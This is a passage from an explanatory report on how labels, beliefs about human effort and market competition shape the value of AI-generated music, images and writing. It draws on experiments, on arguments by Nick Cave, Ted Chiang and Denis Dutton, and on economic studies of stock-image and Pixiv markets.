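| Some tracks are human and some AI (no labels) | 2.89 |

The gap between the first two groups divides into two parts:

$$3.15 - 2.87 = \underbrace{(3.15 - 2.89)}_{\text{soundtrack bonus: } 0.26} + \underbrace{(2.89 - 2.87)}_{\text{AI penalty: } 0.02}$$

In the study by Stammer and colleagues, almost the whole gap in ratings comes from people who thought they were hearing soundtracks and rated the music higher. The researchers treat the result as support for their hypothesis that people like AI music less when they know what it is. But if the AI label had put people off, the group given that label should have rated the music clearly lower than the group without labels.

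The word "soundtrack" implies a human composer, but it also reminds people of films they enjoyed, and a vague synthesizer passage makes more sense behind a scene than by itself. Stammer and colleagues acknowledge that the word may have raised the scores. A plain "composed by a human" might have raised them less or not at all.

The group without labels is also an imperfect baseline, because its members knew that any track might be AI and had to look for signs of it. If suspicion reduces enjoyment as much as certainty does, both groups enjoyed the music less, and comparing them would not reveal the drop. A fourth group that heard the music with no mention of AI would have helped.

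When Stammer and colleagues adjusted for listeners' personalities and attitudes to AI, the soundtrack label's advantage over the AI label fell from 0.28 to 0.21 points (uncertainty range −0.02 to 0.43). They conclude that attitudes matter more than the label. That conclusion is too strong, because the range still includes the original 0.28. They also asked about attitudes at the end of the session, when the label could already have influenced the answers.

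The choice of program affected scores more than any label did. Suno's tracks scored 0.59 points higher than Stable Audio's, about twice the gap between the soundtrack and AI labels. A company that wants people to enjoy its AI music may gain more by improving the model than by hiding that AI made the music.

### Listeners who have to guess

*Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri, 2026) reports a September 2024 experiment in which 152 people compared two pairs of one-minute instrumentals, one pair calm and the other upbeat. Suno made one track in each pair. A producer at Myndstream, the wellness music company where Ray Chaudhuri works, made the other from the same written brief. One group saw correct labels, another saw the labels swapped, and a third had to guess which track was AI-made.

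| Pair | Preferred the AI track, labelled human | Preferred the AI track, no labels | Preferred the AI track, labelled AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 72% | 69% | 41% |
| Upbeat | 50% | 39% | 37% |

In the calm pair, Suno's track won clearly without labels but lost when both tracks were labelled correctly. The result without labels was close to the result when the AI track was labelled as human, which suggests that listeners penalized music labelled as AI. Stammer and colleagues had found the opposite pattern, with their unlabelled group close to the AI group.

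People who aren't told who made a track seem to guess, and the effect of those guesses on the results may explain the difference. In the calm pair, 76.5% of the listeners without labels thought a person had composed Suno's track, so for most of them it was much like hearing it with a human label. They were better at identifying the upbeat tracks, which 57% labelled correctly, and there the result without labels was close to the result with correct labels. In Stammer and colleagues' experiment, listeners without labels leaned slightly towards AI, giving the tracks an average of 3.26 on a scale from 1 (definitely AI) to 6 (definitely human).

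Of the 34 listeners who heard the tracks without labels and preferred Suno's calm track, 32 believed a human had made it. This does not show that people like AI music only when they mistake it for human work, because most of the listeners without labels made that mistake. If preference and belief were unrelated, about 26 of the 34 would still have made it. The evidence for a connection is the difference between 26 and 32, which comes from a single pair of tracks.

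One participant who saw the swapped labels wrote that the piece labelled human, which Suno had made, blew the other "totally away, hands down". When the researchers revealed the swap, 29 of 50 people kept their judgments, 17 changed their minds and 4 gave unclear or mixed answers. Learning that AI made a song after enjoying it may therefore lower people's opinion of it less than seeing an AI label first, although some people may not have wanted to admit that a label had swayed them.

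### Taking a favourite for human work

Liking a work can also make people more likely to believe that a person made it. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analysed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether each of 50 pictures came from a person or from AI. People judged their own favourite picture to be human-made 76.6% of the time, while everyone else judged the same pictures to be human-made only 54.6% of the time. The gap was about as large for AI pictures as for human ones, so it can't just reflect people recognising famous paintings.

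People in this test named their favourite picture last, so they could have chosen it from those they had already judged human. Chen and colleagues therefore reanalysed Porter and Machery's poetry experiment, in which readers rated each poem before guessing who wrote it. Each extra point on a seven-point scale raised the chance of a "human" guess by 11.5 percentage points. Chen and colleagues suggest that when a work moves people, they conclude that a person must have made it. But works that seem human may also be more enjoyable to begin with, and the data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

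Among people with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47% chose an AI picture as their favourite, and 80% of those believed that a person had made it. More than a third of the group therefore mistook their favourite for human work, so they couldn't have avoided it even if they sincerely intended to avoid AI art. They would presumably have disliked the picture if it had been labelled as AI-made.

### Imagining a story behind the music

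A label can also change what people imagine while they listen. In *Is there a “mind” behind the music?*, Wu and Holmes (2026) played eight short piano pieces to 300 people. Four were by composers such as Mozart and Ravel, and AI software had generated the other four using those pieces as models. The pieces were labelled as human or AI compositions, and the labels were right half the time. Listeners imagined a story for 57% of the pieces with a human label and 50% of those with an AI label. They were also less engaged with the stories they imagined under an AI label (3.23 versus 3.42 on a six-point scale). Whether a human or AI had actually composed the piece made no clear difference.

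Listeners also gave the AI-labelled pieces lower ratings for how much they seemed intended to express something. This fits Grice's account of meaning, since a listener who thinks nobody chose the notes for a reason has less cause to look for a story in them. Yet most of the music's effect remained, since half of the AI-labelled pieces still prompted a story. The pieces had no words. Lyrics could weaken the label's influence by telling the story outright, or strengthen it by reminding people that nobody lived through the events.

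### Liking, sharing and paying

Edelblum and Poe (2026), in *Liking Without Endorsing*, compared what people expect from AI music with how they react when they hear it. The University of Dayton's *Listeners say they hate AI music — until they press play* (2026) reports that 88% of people preferred human-made music when they considered the question in the abstract. But within a minute of listening, they rated a song labeled as AI-made as highly as the same song labeled as human-made. Poems labeled as AI-made were still rated lower. Edelblum and Poe think that music affects people too directly for the label to matter much once they hear it. If so, an AI label on a lyric could put people off when they read it but not when they hear it sung.

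Even so, people were 15–25% less willing to endorse the AI music they had enjoyed. Poe says this is because "they just don't want to be seen liking it". Embarrassment can explain why they wouldn't share a song, but they were also less willing to play it again, which they could do in private. A pop career depends on people replaying songs and sharing them with friends, so this reluctance could hurt an artist's career considerably even if nobody dislikes the music.

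Paying for a work is a stricter test than rating it. For *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) had 654 Americans read the first part of a story that GPT-4 had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. Half of them thought Brown had written it, and the other half knew it came from ChatGPT. The researchers then interrupted the story and asked readers how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up, and how many minutes of typing they would do, to read the ending.

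A computer drew a price at random, and anyone who had offered at least that much paid the drawn price, rather than their own offer, to read the ending. This was meant to encourage honest answers, since readers who offered less than the ending was worth to them risked missing it, and those who offered more risked overpaying.

The AI label lowered the story's quality scores by 0.28 standard deviations. If one reader were picked at random from each group, the one who thought a human wrote the story would give the higher score roughly 58% of the time. But the two groups' average offers differed by only 0.2 cents, and they spent about the same time reading. More than a third of participants said they would pay more for human writing, yet the label did not significantly change even their offers.

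This is good evidence that a lower rating doesn't have to mean a lower price, but the participants had already started the story and had only cents at stake. They also couldn't choose a human story instead, unlike shoppers choosing between labelled images online. A reader might pay to finish an AI story that she would never have chosen in a shop.

### AI-assisted work

Raj and colleagues found that readers also rated writing lower when they believed a person had written it with AI's help. Calling the work a collaboration did not reliably reduce the penalty. A songwriter who used AI for a few lines could therefore lose some goodwill by admitting it, which gives her a reason to keep quiet.

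Listeners seem more tolerant of AI when it does a job they seldom think about. In November 2026 Deezer published a second Ipsos survey, as large as the first. In it, 45% of respondents said they would accept their favourite artist using AI to produce, mix or master tracks, while 54% said they would not accept a full track made with little human involvement.

### What people say and what their playlists contain

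In the same survey, 80% of people agreed that services should label both fully AI-generated and AI-assisted music. Among people who stream music, 74% thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated tracks. Deezer contrasts this with its own data, in which nearly 57% of the more than 53,000 people who joined from other streaming services that October already had at least one such track.

The two figures come from different groups. One group answered a survey and the other had just switched to Deezer, and people who switch may differ from other listeners. If the figures described the same people, at least 31% would have to be wrong about their own playlists (74 + 57 − 100). However, one AI song in a library of thousands is enough to count, and some owners may have known about theirs. Deezer also sells tools for detecting AI music, so it has a commercial interest in these figures.

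Still, people who want AI songs to be labelled may also save an unlabelled one. Listeners seldom look into the artist before adding a track they like from one playlist to their own. Demand for labels is better evidence of what listeners want to know than of what they will do once they know it.

### Whether the label effect is shrinking

Attitudes to AI music have recently become more negative. In Luminate's *Consumer Survey Finds Increasing Discomfort With Generative AI in Music* (2026), 44% of Americans were less interested in music made with AI and 24% were more interested. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) reports that net interest fell from −13% to −20% over about six months of 2025, though about a third of people were indifferent. In Deezer's survey, the share of Americans who considered AI a valuable tool for musicians fell by 17 points in a year, to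 37%. In Brazil, the share was 61%.

The effect of a label on how people judge a particular song may not match these opinions. Raj and colleagues found that a penalty for writing labelled as AI-made persisted from March 2023 to June 2024, but they leave open whether it will last. De Rooij found that the effect on visual art varied with people's age, and suggests a generational shift. The music experiments used different genres, labels and questions, so comparing them by date can't reveal a trend.

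Stammer and colleagues suspect that people who once found AI music fascinating may come to see it as a threat as it improves. The AI label could then lower listeners' opinion of the songs more, even as the songs get better. Researchers could test this by repeating an old experiment with its original tracks and labels, so that only the listeners differ.

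## Whether creative value depends on perceived human effort

People tend to rate a work slightly lower when they believe AI made it. This may be because they assume that nobody worked on it for long, or that nobody ever felt what its words describe. Some artists and philosophers think human effort is itself part of what makes a song valuable, so a song made without it would be worth less even if it sounded exactly the same.

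### Nick Cave on the struggle to write

In January 2023 a fan sent Nick Cave lyrics that ChatGPT had written in Cave's style, with a chorus that begins "I am the sinner, I am the saint". Cave (2023) replied in *Issue #218 / January 2023* of his newsletter, the Red Hand Files, that the song "sucks". His other objection would apply even to better lyrics. He wrote that songs come out of suffering, by which he meant the inner struggle of writing them. In his view, a songwriter has to give up what worked before and go beyond what she thought she could do to write something new, and listeners then recognise their own struggles in the song. Cave thinks ChatGPT can only copy the surface of a song, because it has no such limits to overcome.

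He held the main part of this view before ChatGPT existed. Brain Pickings' *Music, Feeling, and Transcendence* (2019) quotes him as saying that a great song inspires awe almost entirely because human beings are limited and have the audacity to reach further.

Many human songwriters fail this test. Open Culture's *ChatGPT Writes a Song in the Style of Nick Cave* points out that many musicians have been content to turn out the same songs for decades, and suggests that they have more to fear from ChatGPT than Cave does. Cave could accept this, since he was describing what makes a song great, but his argument would then cover only a few songwriters and exclude most of those who worry about their income.

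Cave has since softened his view of AI, though not of song generators. The Line of Best Fit's *Nick Cave expands on his ChatGPT opinion* reports that later in 2023 he said he had no objection to AI in general. Two years later, the filmmaker Andrew Dominik surprised him with a film for the fortieth anniversary of Cave's song "Tupelo", using AI to animate old photographs of Elvis Presley. Cave (2025), in *Issue #332 / July 2025*, called the film soulful and said that it had changed his mind "to some extent" about AI as an artistic device. He kept his reservations about platforms that remove the struggle from making music. He had complained in Mouriquand (2024), *Nick Cave on the ‘unbelievably disturbing’ impact of AI in music*, that AI goes "straight to the commodity". By November 2026 he was harsher still, and Reilly (2026), in *Nick Cave hits out at ‘demonic potential’ of AI song generators*,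 quotes him calling Suno's fifteen-second songs an affront to any songwriter who has lived, struggled and "earned the right to create a song".

Cave's opinion of AI-generated songs has changed the most. In *Issue #359 / April 2026*, he wrote that the generators were already "too good", or soon would be, and that their songs might even be superior to human ones while having no soul (Cave, 2026).

Cave's concession that an AI song can be indistinguishable from a human one weakens his argument. In the same letter, he says that people value music partly because they perceive, on some level, the songwriter's struggle and her victory over it. If he is right that the songs can be indistinguishable, listeners can't be hearing the struggle in the sound and must be assuming that it took place. A listener who weeps at an AI song because she thinks a person wrote it has the experience Cave describes,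 although she is wrong about its cause. Cave can still say that she was cheated, even though she might never have noticed.

### Ted Chiang's count of choices

In *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art*, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2024) defines art as the result of making a lot of choices. Someone who writes a ten-thousand-word story makes roughly ten thousand choices, one for each word, while someone who types a hundred-word prompt makes about a hundred. If a program turns that prompt into a ten-thousand-word story, it has to make the remaining choices. It can average what other writers have done, which is bland, or imitate one writer, which is derivative.

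Chiang rejects the obvious reply that the user makes the important choices, such as the plot. He thinks people make this mistake about art forms they don't practise. Novelists often meet someone who offers to share a great idea for a book in exchange for half the proceeds, as if writing the sentences were a chore. Chiang doubts that anyone could replace every sentence of a thriller with one that meant the same and end up with an equally thrilling book.

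Chiang's method, which counts roughly one choice per word, gives a different result for songs. A pop lyric might have 300 words, so a hundred-word prompt contains a third as many choices. But a recording also involves many choices that aren't on a lyric sheet, such as how long the singer holds a note or where the drummer falls slightly behind the beat. A user who types a prompt and accepts the result makes almost none of these.

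Counting choices also gives each one the same weight, which makes it hard to say what selection is worth. Chiang's own example is the film director Bennett Miller, who generated more than 100,000 images with DALL-E 2, repeatedly revising his instructions, to get 20 for an exhibition. Chiang thinks someone who works with such fine control could deserve to be called an artist, so he doesn't object to AI in principle. He predicts that companies won't build tools for people like Miller, because they want to sell a product that gives users far more than they put in. This prediction is already partly wrong for music, since Suno now lets users change one word of a finished song.

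Chiang's low opinion of AI fiction is also dated. The fine-tuned models that beat trained writers in the blind tests were imitating other authors, which he calls derivative. He could reasonably answer that the human writers in those tests were imitating too. But if readers enjoy a good imitation, its lack of originality doesn't protect people who write that kind of book from AI competition.

### A work of art as an achievement

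The philosopher of art Denis Dutton held that a work's value lies in what the artist achieved. In his 1979 essay *Artistic Crimes*, he argued that every work of art, even a painting, is in some sense a performance, because it results from a person dealing with particular problems. He imagined two people listening to a recording of a piano piece by Liszt. One is thrilled by the pianist's speed until the other explains that the pianist played it slowly and the engineers sped up the tape. The sound is the same, but the achievement the listener admired never took place. Dutton objected to forgery on similar grounds, because a forger misleads people about what he has achieved, even if his picture is beautiful.

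Nobody sang the high notes in a Suno song, so a listener who marvels at the singer makes the same mistake as the man who admired the pianist. She could admire Suno's engineers for building a program that produces such notes, but that is a different achievement from singing them. This argument is better than Cave's in one respect because it doesn't require the artist to suffer. Playing Liszt is still an achievement for a pianist who finds it easy. The argument also fits chess, where human champions still have fans although computers have long played better.

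People watch a chess champion to admire skill, but they use most music for other purposes. Someone who wants a piano piece to fall asleep to loses nothing if engineers changed the recording's speed. Dutton shows that she would be wrong to admire the pianist's dexterity, but that doesn't give her a reason to enjoy the sound less.

### Eighteen hours for a poem

The effort heuristic is the idea that people think more of a work when they believe someone spent longer on it. Experiments can test this idea, but they can't settle what a song is really worth. *The effort heuristic* (Kruger, Wirtz and colleagues, 2004) reports three experiments that varied how long the maker had supposedly taken.

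In one experiment, everyone read the same poem, but some believed the poet had spent 4 hours on it and others believed 18. Those who believed 18 rated the poem higher and thought a poetry magazine would pay more for it.

The second experiment used two abstract paintings by the same artist, *12 Lines* and *Big Abstract*. Half the participants were told that *12 Lines* had taken 4 hours and *Big Abstract* 26, and the other half were told the reverse. Participants preferred *12 Lines* when they thought it had taken longer, and tended to prefer *Big Abstract* when they thought it had. Those who considered themselves art experts relied on the hours as much as everyone else.

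In Kruger and colleagues' third experiment, people rated pictures of medieval arms and armour. They rated one piece higher when told that the blacksmith had spent 110 hours on it rather than 15, and the difference was larger when the picture was blurred. The researchers expected blurring to have this effect because people who can't see an object clearly have little other information to judge it by. If the same is true of songs, beliefs about effort should matter most to listeners who aren't sure what they think of the music.

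The evidence for the effort heuristic has since weakened, particularly for writing. Ziano, Yeung and colleagues (2023), in *"The Effort Heuristic" Revisited*, repeated the first two experiments and replicated the result for the paintings. For the poem, which is the closest of the three kinds of object to a song lyric, their first attempt did not replicate the result, and a revised second attempt gave mixed results.

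People don't always see long hours as a sign of quality. In *Of great art and untalented artists*, Cho and Schwarz (2008) told some participants that good art takes effort and others that it takes talent. Only those told that it takes effort inferred high quality from long work. People who believe good art takes talent can see slow work as a sign that the artist lacks it. The researchers got a similar result more subtly, by changing whether participants judged the work's quality or the artist's talent first.

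Speed alone probably doesn't explain the reaction to AI. If a famous songwriter says that a song took her fifteen minutes, some fans will admire her more for it, but the same fans may think a song worthless because Suno made it in fifteen seconds. Kruger's experiments compared more human effort with less, so they don't test what happens when people believe that no person did the work.

### Originals, copies and handmade gifts

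Research on copies comes closer to that comparison. In *Art and Authenticity* (2012), the psychologists George Newman and Paul Bloom asked people to imagine a perfect duplicate of an original object and judge what each was worth. Across five experiments, they found two main reasons why people value an original artwork more. People see the original as a unique creative act, much as Dutton thought, and they care whether the artist physically touched it.

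An artist's physical contact with a work can hardly matter for songs, since every stream of a Taylor Swift recording is a copy and her fans don't value it less for that. The creative act can still matter, because every copy reproduces a performance Swift gave, whereas nobody performed the AI song.

Buyers also pay extra for handmade goods. In *The Handmade Effect* (2015), Christoph Fuchs, Martin Schreier and Stijn van Osselaer found that people liked products more when they believed they were handmade, largely because such products seemed to "contain love". This explanation held up after they accounted for perceived effort, the more obvious explanation, as well as quality and uniqueness. People were also keener to buy handmade products as gifts for loved ones, but not for more distant recipients.

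If music works the same way, the premium for human songs should be largest for weddings and funerals and close to zero for gyms. A couple who commission a wedding song want somebody to have thought about them, so the premium would be for that thought rather than for the hours of work as such.

### Whether effort explains the lower ratings of AI art

In *Humans versus AI* (2023), Bellaiche and colleagues tested whether perceived effort helps explain how people react to AI art. They showed people paintings that were all made by AI but randomly labeled "human-created" or "AI-created". People rated the paintings higher for liking, beauty, profundity and worth when they were labeled "human-created". In a second study, participants also rated how much effort each painting seemed to have taken and how much of a story it told. The label's effect on liking and beauty varied with these two ratings,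 while its effect on profundity and worth varied instead with people's attitudes to AI.

Cave thinks struggle makes a song profound, while a catchy tune needs no soul. The result of this study is nearly the reverse of what he would predict, because effort made more difference to whether people found a picture pretty.

Magni, Park and Chao found clearer support for a link between perceived effort and judged creativity in *Humans as Creativity Gatekeepers* (2024), which reports four experiments with about 2,000 people. Participants sometimes rated a product as less creative when they believed AI had made it. They consistently thought that AI had put in less effort than a person would have, and this belief statistically accounted for the lower creativity ratings.

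Such an analysis can't prove that effort is the cause. When people learn that AI made a picture, they change their minds about several things at once, including the maker's talent and whether the maker felt anything. Because these beliefs go together, a questionnaire that asks only about effort will make effort appear responsible for the effects of all of them. A better test would keep AI as the maker and vary the human work. Researchers might tell half the participants that someone typed one sentence and took the first picture, and the other half that he went through thousands, as Miller did. The second account should restore much of the picture's lost value if labour is what matters, but very little if people mainly object to the absence of a human hand.

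### Illustrators who stopped early

AI also changes how much effort artists choose to put in. Chen, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Better Technology, Worse Motivation*, asked 219 professional and student artists to illustrate two passages from well-known novels, with up to 150 minutes for each. Of these, 168 worked without AI the first time and could use an image generator the second time. The other 51 worked without AI both times. Everyone received a small fee and could win prizes worth up to a hundred times as much, which gave them a reason to try hard.

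The researchers recorded the artists at work and took a snapshot of each picture every 15 minutes. At least five experts, who didn't know whether the artist had used AI, then scored each picture from 0 to 100. Artists who used the generator averaged 53 points after 15 minutes, a score that took them an hour to reach without it. Further work improved their pictures much less. Among artists who used the full 150 minutes, those with AI no longer had a clear lead.

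Artists with access to AI spent 24 fewer minutes on average than those who never had it, and many stopped after about an hour. Their work was slightly better on average, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

Chen and colleagues call this a "mediocrity trap" and emphasise that 36% of the artists did worse with AI, most of whom had also spent less time. But each artist drew two different scenes, and if nothing had changed between the two tasks, about half would have done worse on the second by luck alone. The remaining 64% of the artists did better with AI, and the share of poor pictures fell. The experiment is therefore good evidence that AI makes artists work for less time, but weak evidence that it makes their pictures mediocre.

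It also suggests that time spent is a poor guide to quality. Without AI, artists who worked longer produced better pictures, but only by about 0.3 points out of 100 for every extra ten minutes. With AI, the connection disappeared, so the time an illustration took may no longer indicate how good it is.

### Labour, skill, sincerity and a relationship

Cave, Chiang and Dutton all seem to defend human effort, but "effort" can stand for at least four things:

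- Labour is the time and hardship that went into the work.
- Skill is the ability that the work displays.
- Sincerity means that the maker felt or believed what the work expresses.
- A relationship is a connection between the audience and a particular person, who made the work or made it for them.

A work can have any of these four without the others. Dutton's pianist needs only skill. Cave usually has all four in mind, which makes his letters moving and his argument hard to test.

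Chiang moves from labour and skill to sincerity without saying so. He begins with the thousands of choices in a story, which take labour and skill. Later he discusses a Google commercial in which a father uses AI to write his daughter's fan letter to an Olympic athlete. Viewers hated it, though Chiang admits that the girl's own letter would have been much like countless others. Its value would have come from her meaning it. He says the same of "I'm sorry", which people have said millions of times but which is still valuable when sincere. A two-word apology involves almost no choices, so the number of choices can't explain why it matters.

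Artists who use AI give up different things depending on which tasks they hand over. A songwriter who lets AI mix her recording saves some labour and loses nothing that most fans care about. The poet behind Xania Monet leaves the singing to Suno. Her songs can still be sincere, because the words are her own poems, and fans who love the words can have a relationship with her. But they would be mistaken to admire her for the singing. Miller gave up the skill of painting or photographing his pictures himself, but he put in more labour than many painters.

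Differences in skill mattered less among the illustrators who used AI. Among those who never used it, artists who did well on the first picture tended to do well on the second (a correlation of 0.43). Among those who did, the correlation was only 0.13. Chen and colleagues think this is because the program took over much of the drawing, so the artists differed mainly in their ideas. If so, AI helps people who have good ideas but can't draw, while people who draw well but have ordinary ideas lose an advantage that took years to acquire.

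The commercial is the clearest example of lost value. The father used AI to save his daughter ten minutes on a letter that would have mattered only because she wrote it. Chiang notes that people happily send greeting cards containing a stranger's verse, but don't copy the verse out by hand and present it as their own. The card can still be sincere if the sender doesn't pretend to have written the verse. An artist who is open about using AI can make the same defence, although the experiments with labels suggest that audiences may still rate her work lower.

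Effort can also be valuable to the artist, as some of the writers who had preferred AI text in a blind test later argued. Chiang compares students who use ChatGPT for their essays to someone who brings a forklift into the weight room, which lifts the weights without making anyone stronger. This is a good reason for artists to keep writing songs, but it doesn't give listeners a reason to buy them.

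### Photographs, samples and songs that came quickly

Photography is the usual counterexample to the claim that art needs labour, since pressing a button takes almost no time. Chiang replies that photography seemed that simple only at first. He says people gradually discovered how many choices a camera offers, and anyone can now tell an amateur's pictures from a professional's. He doubts that text prompts offer as many choices. He may be right, but early critics of photography also judged a new tool by its simplest use.

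Hip-hop producers face a different objection, because the labour in their records is often someone else's. Clyde Stubblefield, James Brown's drummer, played a short solo on the 1970 single "Funky Drummer" that producers have since reused in hundreds of songs. Listeners credit these producers with finding the solo and building something new around it, even though they didn't play the drums. Chiang imagines a student who hands in a five-page quotation because it expresses exactly what she wanted to say. Looping somebody's entire chorus is much like that, but cutting two seconds of drumming into pieces isn't. Even then, a curious listener can look up the drummer on a sampled record, whereas an AI song draws on so many recordings that nobody can say whose drumming it is.

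Good songs can come quickly. Paul McCartney woke up one morning with the tune of "Yesterday" in his head, and it came so easily that he worried he had stolen it. The words took him much longer. Hardly anyone thinks the tune is the lesser half of the song, though it would be if value depended on labour.

Defenders of effort usually answer that quickly made art draws on earlier work. When the painter James Whistler sued the critic John Ruskin for libel in 1878, a lawyer asked him whether he charged 200 guineas for two days' labour. Whistler said that he charged it for the knowledge of a lifetime. This is a good answer, but it also applies to Suno, which can generate a song in fifteen seconds because its model trained on more music than any person could hear. If people valued preparation in itself, they would give the model credit for it. They don't, so they must care more about whether a human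 made the effort than about the effort itself.

### Singers who didn't write the song

Pop audiences have long accepted that the person they admire did only part of the work. Dolly Parton wrote "I Will Always Love You" about ending her professional partnership with the television host Porter Wagoner. Whitney Houston later had a worldwide hit with it, and millions of people have taken it for a song about a lover. Few listeners feel deceived, even though Houston hadn't lived the story and Parton wasn't writing about a romance.

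Listeners did feel deceived by Milli Vanilli, a duo who won the Grammy for best new artist in 1990 and lost it the same year, after their producer admitted that other people had sung on their records. The records sounded the same after the admission. Dutton's theory explains the difference well, because fans of both acts admired the singing, but only Houston had done her own.

It matters which part of the work an audience credits to the artist. A singer who has always performed other people's songs could probably record AI lyrics without much trouble. If AI produced her voice, she would be in the position of Milli Vanilli, who lip-synced to other singers' vocals. Taylor Swift's fans also admire her as a writer, so learning that ChatGPT had written her lyrics could hurt her far more than it would hurt a singer who had never claimed to write. Rappers also claim to write their own verses. When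 Meek Mill accused Drake in 2015 of using a ghostwriter, it caused a scandal, but Drake stayed at the top of the charts, so fans can apparently care about authorship and still keep listening.

### Listeners who never ask

Beliefs about effort can affect only people who have them, and shoppers seldom have any about the music in a supermarket. Cave might say that these shoppers miss most of what music has to offer, but if so, they also missed it when people wrote the songs.

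Other listeners have always assumed that a person made the song. Cave's argument depends on this assumption, and AI songs weaken the assumption even for music that people made. A listener who has once mistaken an AI song for a person's may doubt the next unknown singer and stop giving her credit for a struggle that really took place. Famous artists have less to fear because the public already knows who they are. An unknown songwriter may have to show that she did the work, for instance by performing the song live.

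## How AI work affects human artists' sales: images and books

An unknown songwriter who proves that she wrote her song still has to compete with AI-generated songs. If listeners would play an AI song in place of hers, the two are substitutes, and more AI songs mean less demand for hers. She might respond by making fewer songs, which economists call crowd-out. Or she might keep making them but earn less from each because more songs compete for the same listeners, which is called market dilution. Some of the most detailed measurements of both effects come from stock images, anime drawings and e-books.

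### How one more choice takes sales

Economists often describe competition between products with a logit model. It gives each option a score, $u$, for how much people like it on average, and assumes that individual tastes vary at random around that score. The share of people who choose option $i$ is

$$s_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

The same formula, with a temperature of 1, turns a language model's scores into probabilities for the next word.

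Suppose a human work has a score of 1 and buying nothing has a score of 0. Then $e/(e+1)$, or 73%, of people buy the human work. The table shows what happens in this invented example when AI works are also for sale.

| AI works on offer | Choose the human work | Choose an AI work | Buy nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 0% | 27% |
| One, with u = 0 | 58% | 21% | 21% |
| The same one, with a label that lowers u to −1 | 67% | 9% | 24% |
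| A hundred poor ones, each with u = −3 | 31% | 57% | 11% |

When one AI work competes with a human artist's work, her sales fall by about a fifth, even though people like the AI work less. Total sales still rise, because some of the people who choose the AI work would otherwise have bought nothing. If a label on the AI work puts buyers off, the artist regains more than half of her lost sales.

In the last row, each AI work attracts only 0.6% of people, but together they take more than half of the market. This arithmetic underlies the fear that AI could ruin artists through volume alone, and it exaggerates the danger. The simple model assumes that a buyer's taste for each work is independent of her taste for the others, so every extra work is another chance to please her. But a reader who dislikes one dull thriller will probably dislike a hundred others written from similar prompts.

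A nested logit corrects for this. It puts the works in a group, called a nest, and adds a number σ between 0 and 1 for how closely a person's tastes for works in the nest go together:

$$s_i = \frac{e^{u_i/(1-\sigma)}}{D} \times \frac{D^{1-\sigma}}{1+D^{1-\sigma}}, \qquad D = \sum_j e^{u_j/(1-\sigma)}$$

The left-hand fraction is the work's share of purchases, and the right-hand one is the share of people who buy anything. When σ is 0, the formula reduces to the simple logit. For books, the economists Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel use a σ of 0.443, which they estimated in earlier research. With that value, the hundred poor works reduce the human share from 73% to 69%, rather than to 31% as in the simple model.

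The difference has two causes. A hundred identical works add only as much to the nest as 13 would in the simple model ($100^{0.557} \approx 13$). Dividing the scores by $1-\sigma$ also widens the gap between good and bad works, as a low temperature does between likely and unlikely words. But the correction doesn't help the artist if one AI work has the same score as hers, because her share is then 40% in the nested model and 42% in the simple one. On these assumptions, one AI work as good as her own reduces her share more than a hundred bad ones do.

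Neither model includes the difficulty buyers have in finding a work. A hundred bad thrillers that nobody buys can still reduce a good one's sales by pushing it off the first page of search results.

### Labelled AI images on a stock-image site

Stock-image sites sell pictures to businesses, bloggers and journalists, who usually need an illustration and don't know the artist. Goldberg and Lam (2025) studied one of the largest sites in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*. Its buyers pay a monthly subscription for a fixed number of images, and every image costs the same, so AI images couldn't outsell human-made ones by being cheaper.

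In December 2022 the site announced that it would accept AI images, and the policy took effect six months later. Artists had to label any image that they had made wholly or partly with AI, and the site suspended the accounts of those it caught lying. It continued to ban AI from pictures of real brands, such as Starbucks or Chanel, for legal reasons. This gave the researchers a comparison group. They treated each of 1,841 search keywords as a small market, 395 of them for brands, and calculated

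$$\text{effect} = (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{AI allowed}} - (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{AI banned}}$$

Economists call this difference-in-differences. A site-wide change, such as a fall in advertising, should affect both groups of markets and cancel out.

Goldberg (2026), in *Generative AI & Creative Goods*, gives newer estimates from the same policy change:

| Change caused by allowing AI | All images | Images made without AI |
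|---|---|---|
| Images produced | +136% | −15% |
| Active artists | +47% | −29% |
| Sales | +82% | −28% |

Like the single AI work in the logit example, AI images brought in new sales and also took sales from human artists. Some of the fall in human sales must have come from artists leaving, since buyers can't buy images that were never made. But human sales fell by 28% while the number of human images fell by 15%, which means very roughly 15% fewer sales per image. So buyers were also passing over human images that were still on offer, even though the quality of human images rose by 2% on a measure based on their content, probably because the weaker artists left.

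Buyers bought the AI images even though they could see the labels. In experiments, labels lowered people's opinion of songs and stories, but these buyers had a different purpose, so the findings don't contradict each other. Goldberg and Lam give the example of a journalist who needs a picture of a woman filling up her car for an article about petrol prices. Like the café owner who wants inoffensive jazz, the journalist has little reason to care whether the artist struggled.

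Competition for sales can't explain all of the crowd-out. In the 2025 estimates, human production fell by about 14% in the six months between the policy's announcement and its start. Some artists may have left because they expected to lose sales, and others may have left in protest.

The brand markets are also an imperfect comparison. Before the change, buyers bought 82% of new images in the brand markets and 24% in the AI markets. Artists may also have switched from ordinary pictures to brand pictures to escape AI, which would have raised production in the comparison group and made AI's effect look larger than it was. Goldberg and Lam checked for this by giving more weight to the brand markets whose images least resembled those in the AI markets, and got similar results. The two groups had also moved in parallel before the announcement, which is the main reason to think AI caused the later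 gap.

In the 2025 estimates, human production fell by about 17% in markets for pictures of people and by 23% in the others. The site requires a signed release from anyone whose likeness appears in an image, which is difficult to provide for an AI-generated face. Legal rules can therefore protect some human work even when a label doesn't. The newer results also show human artists moving into kinds of picture where they face less competition from AI images. That may not protect them for long, since the 2025 paper found that production in small, specialised markets shifted almost completely to AI.

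### Illustrators and comic artists on Pixiv

Pixiv is a Japanese site where people post drawings in the style of anime and manga. Viewing is mostly free, and artists earn money from subscriptions and commissions. In October 2022, the AI writing service NovelAI launched an image generator that was unusually good at this style and cost as little as $10 a month. By November, AI had made about 22% of the new illustrations on Pixiv but only 4% of the comics. A comic character has to look the same in every panel, but the generator kept changing details of the clothes.

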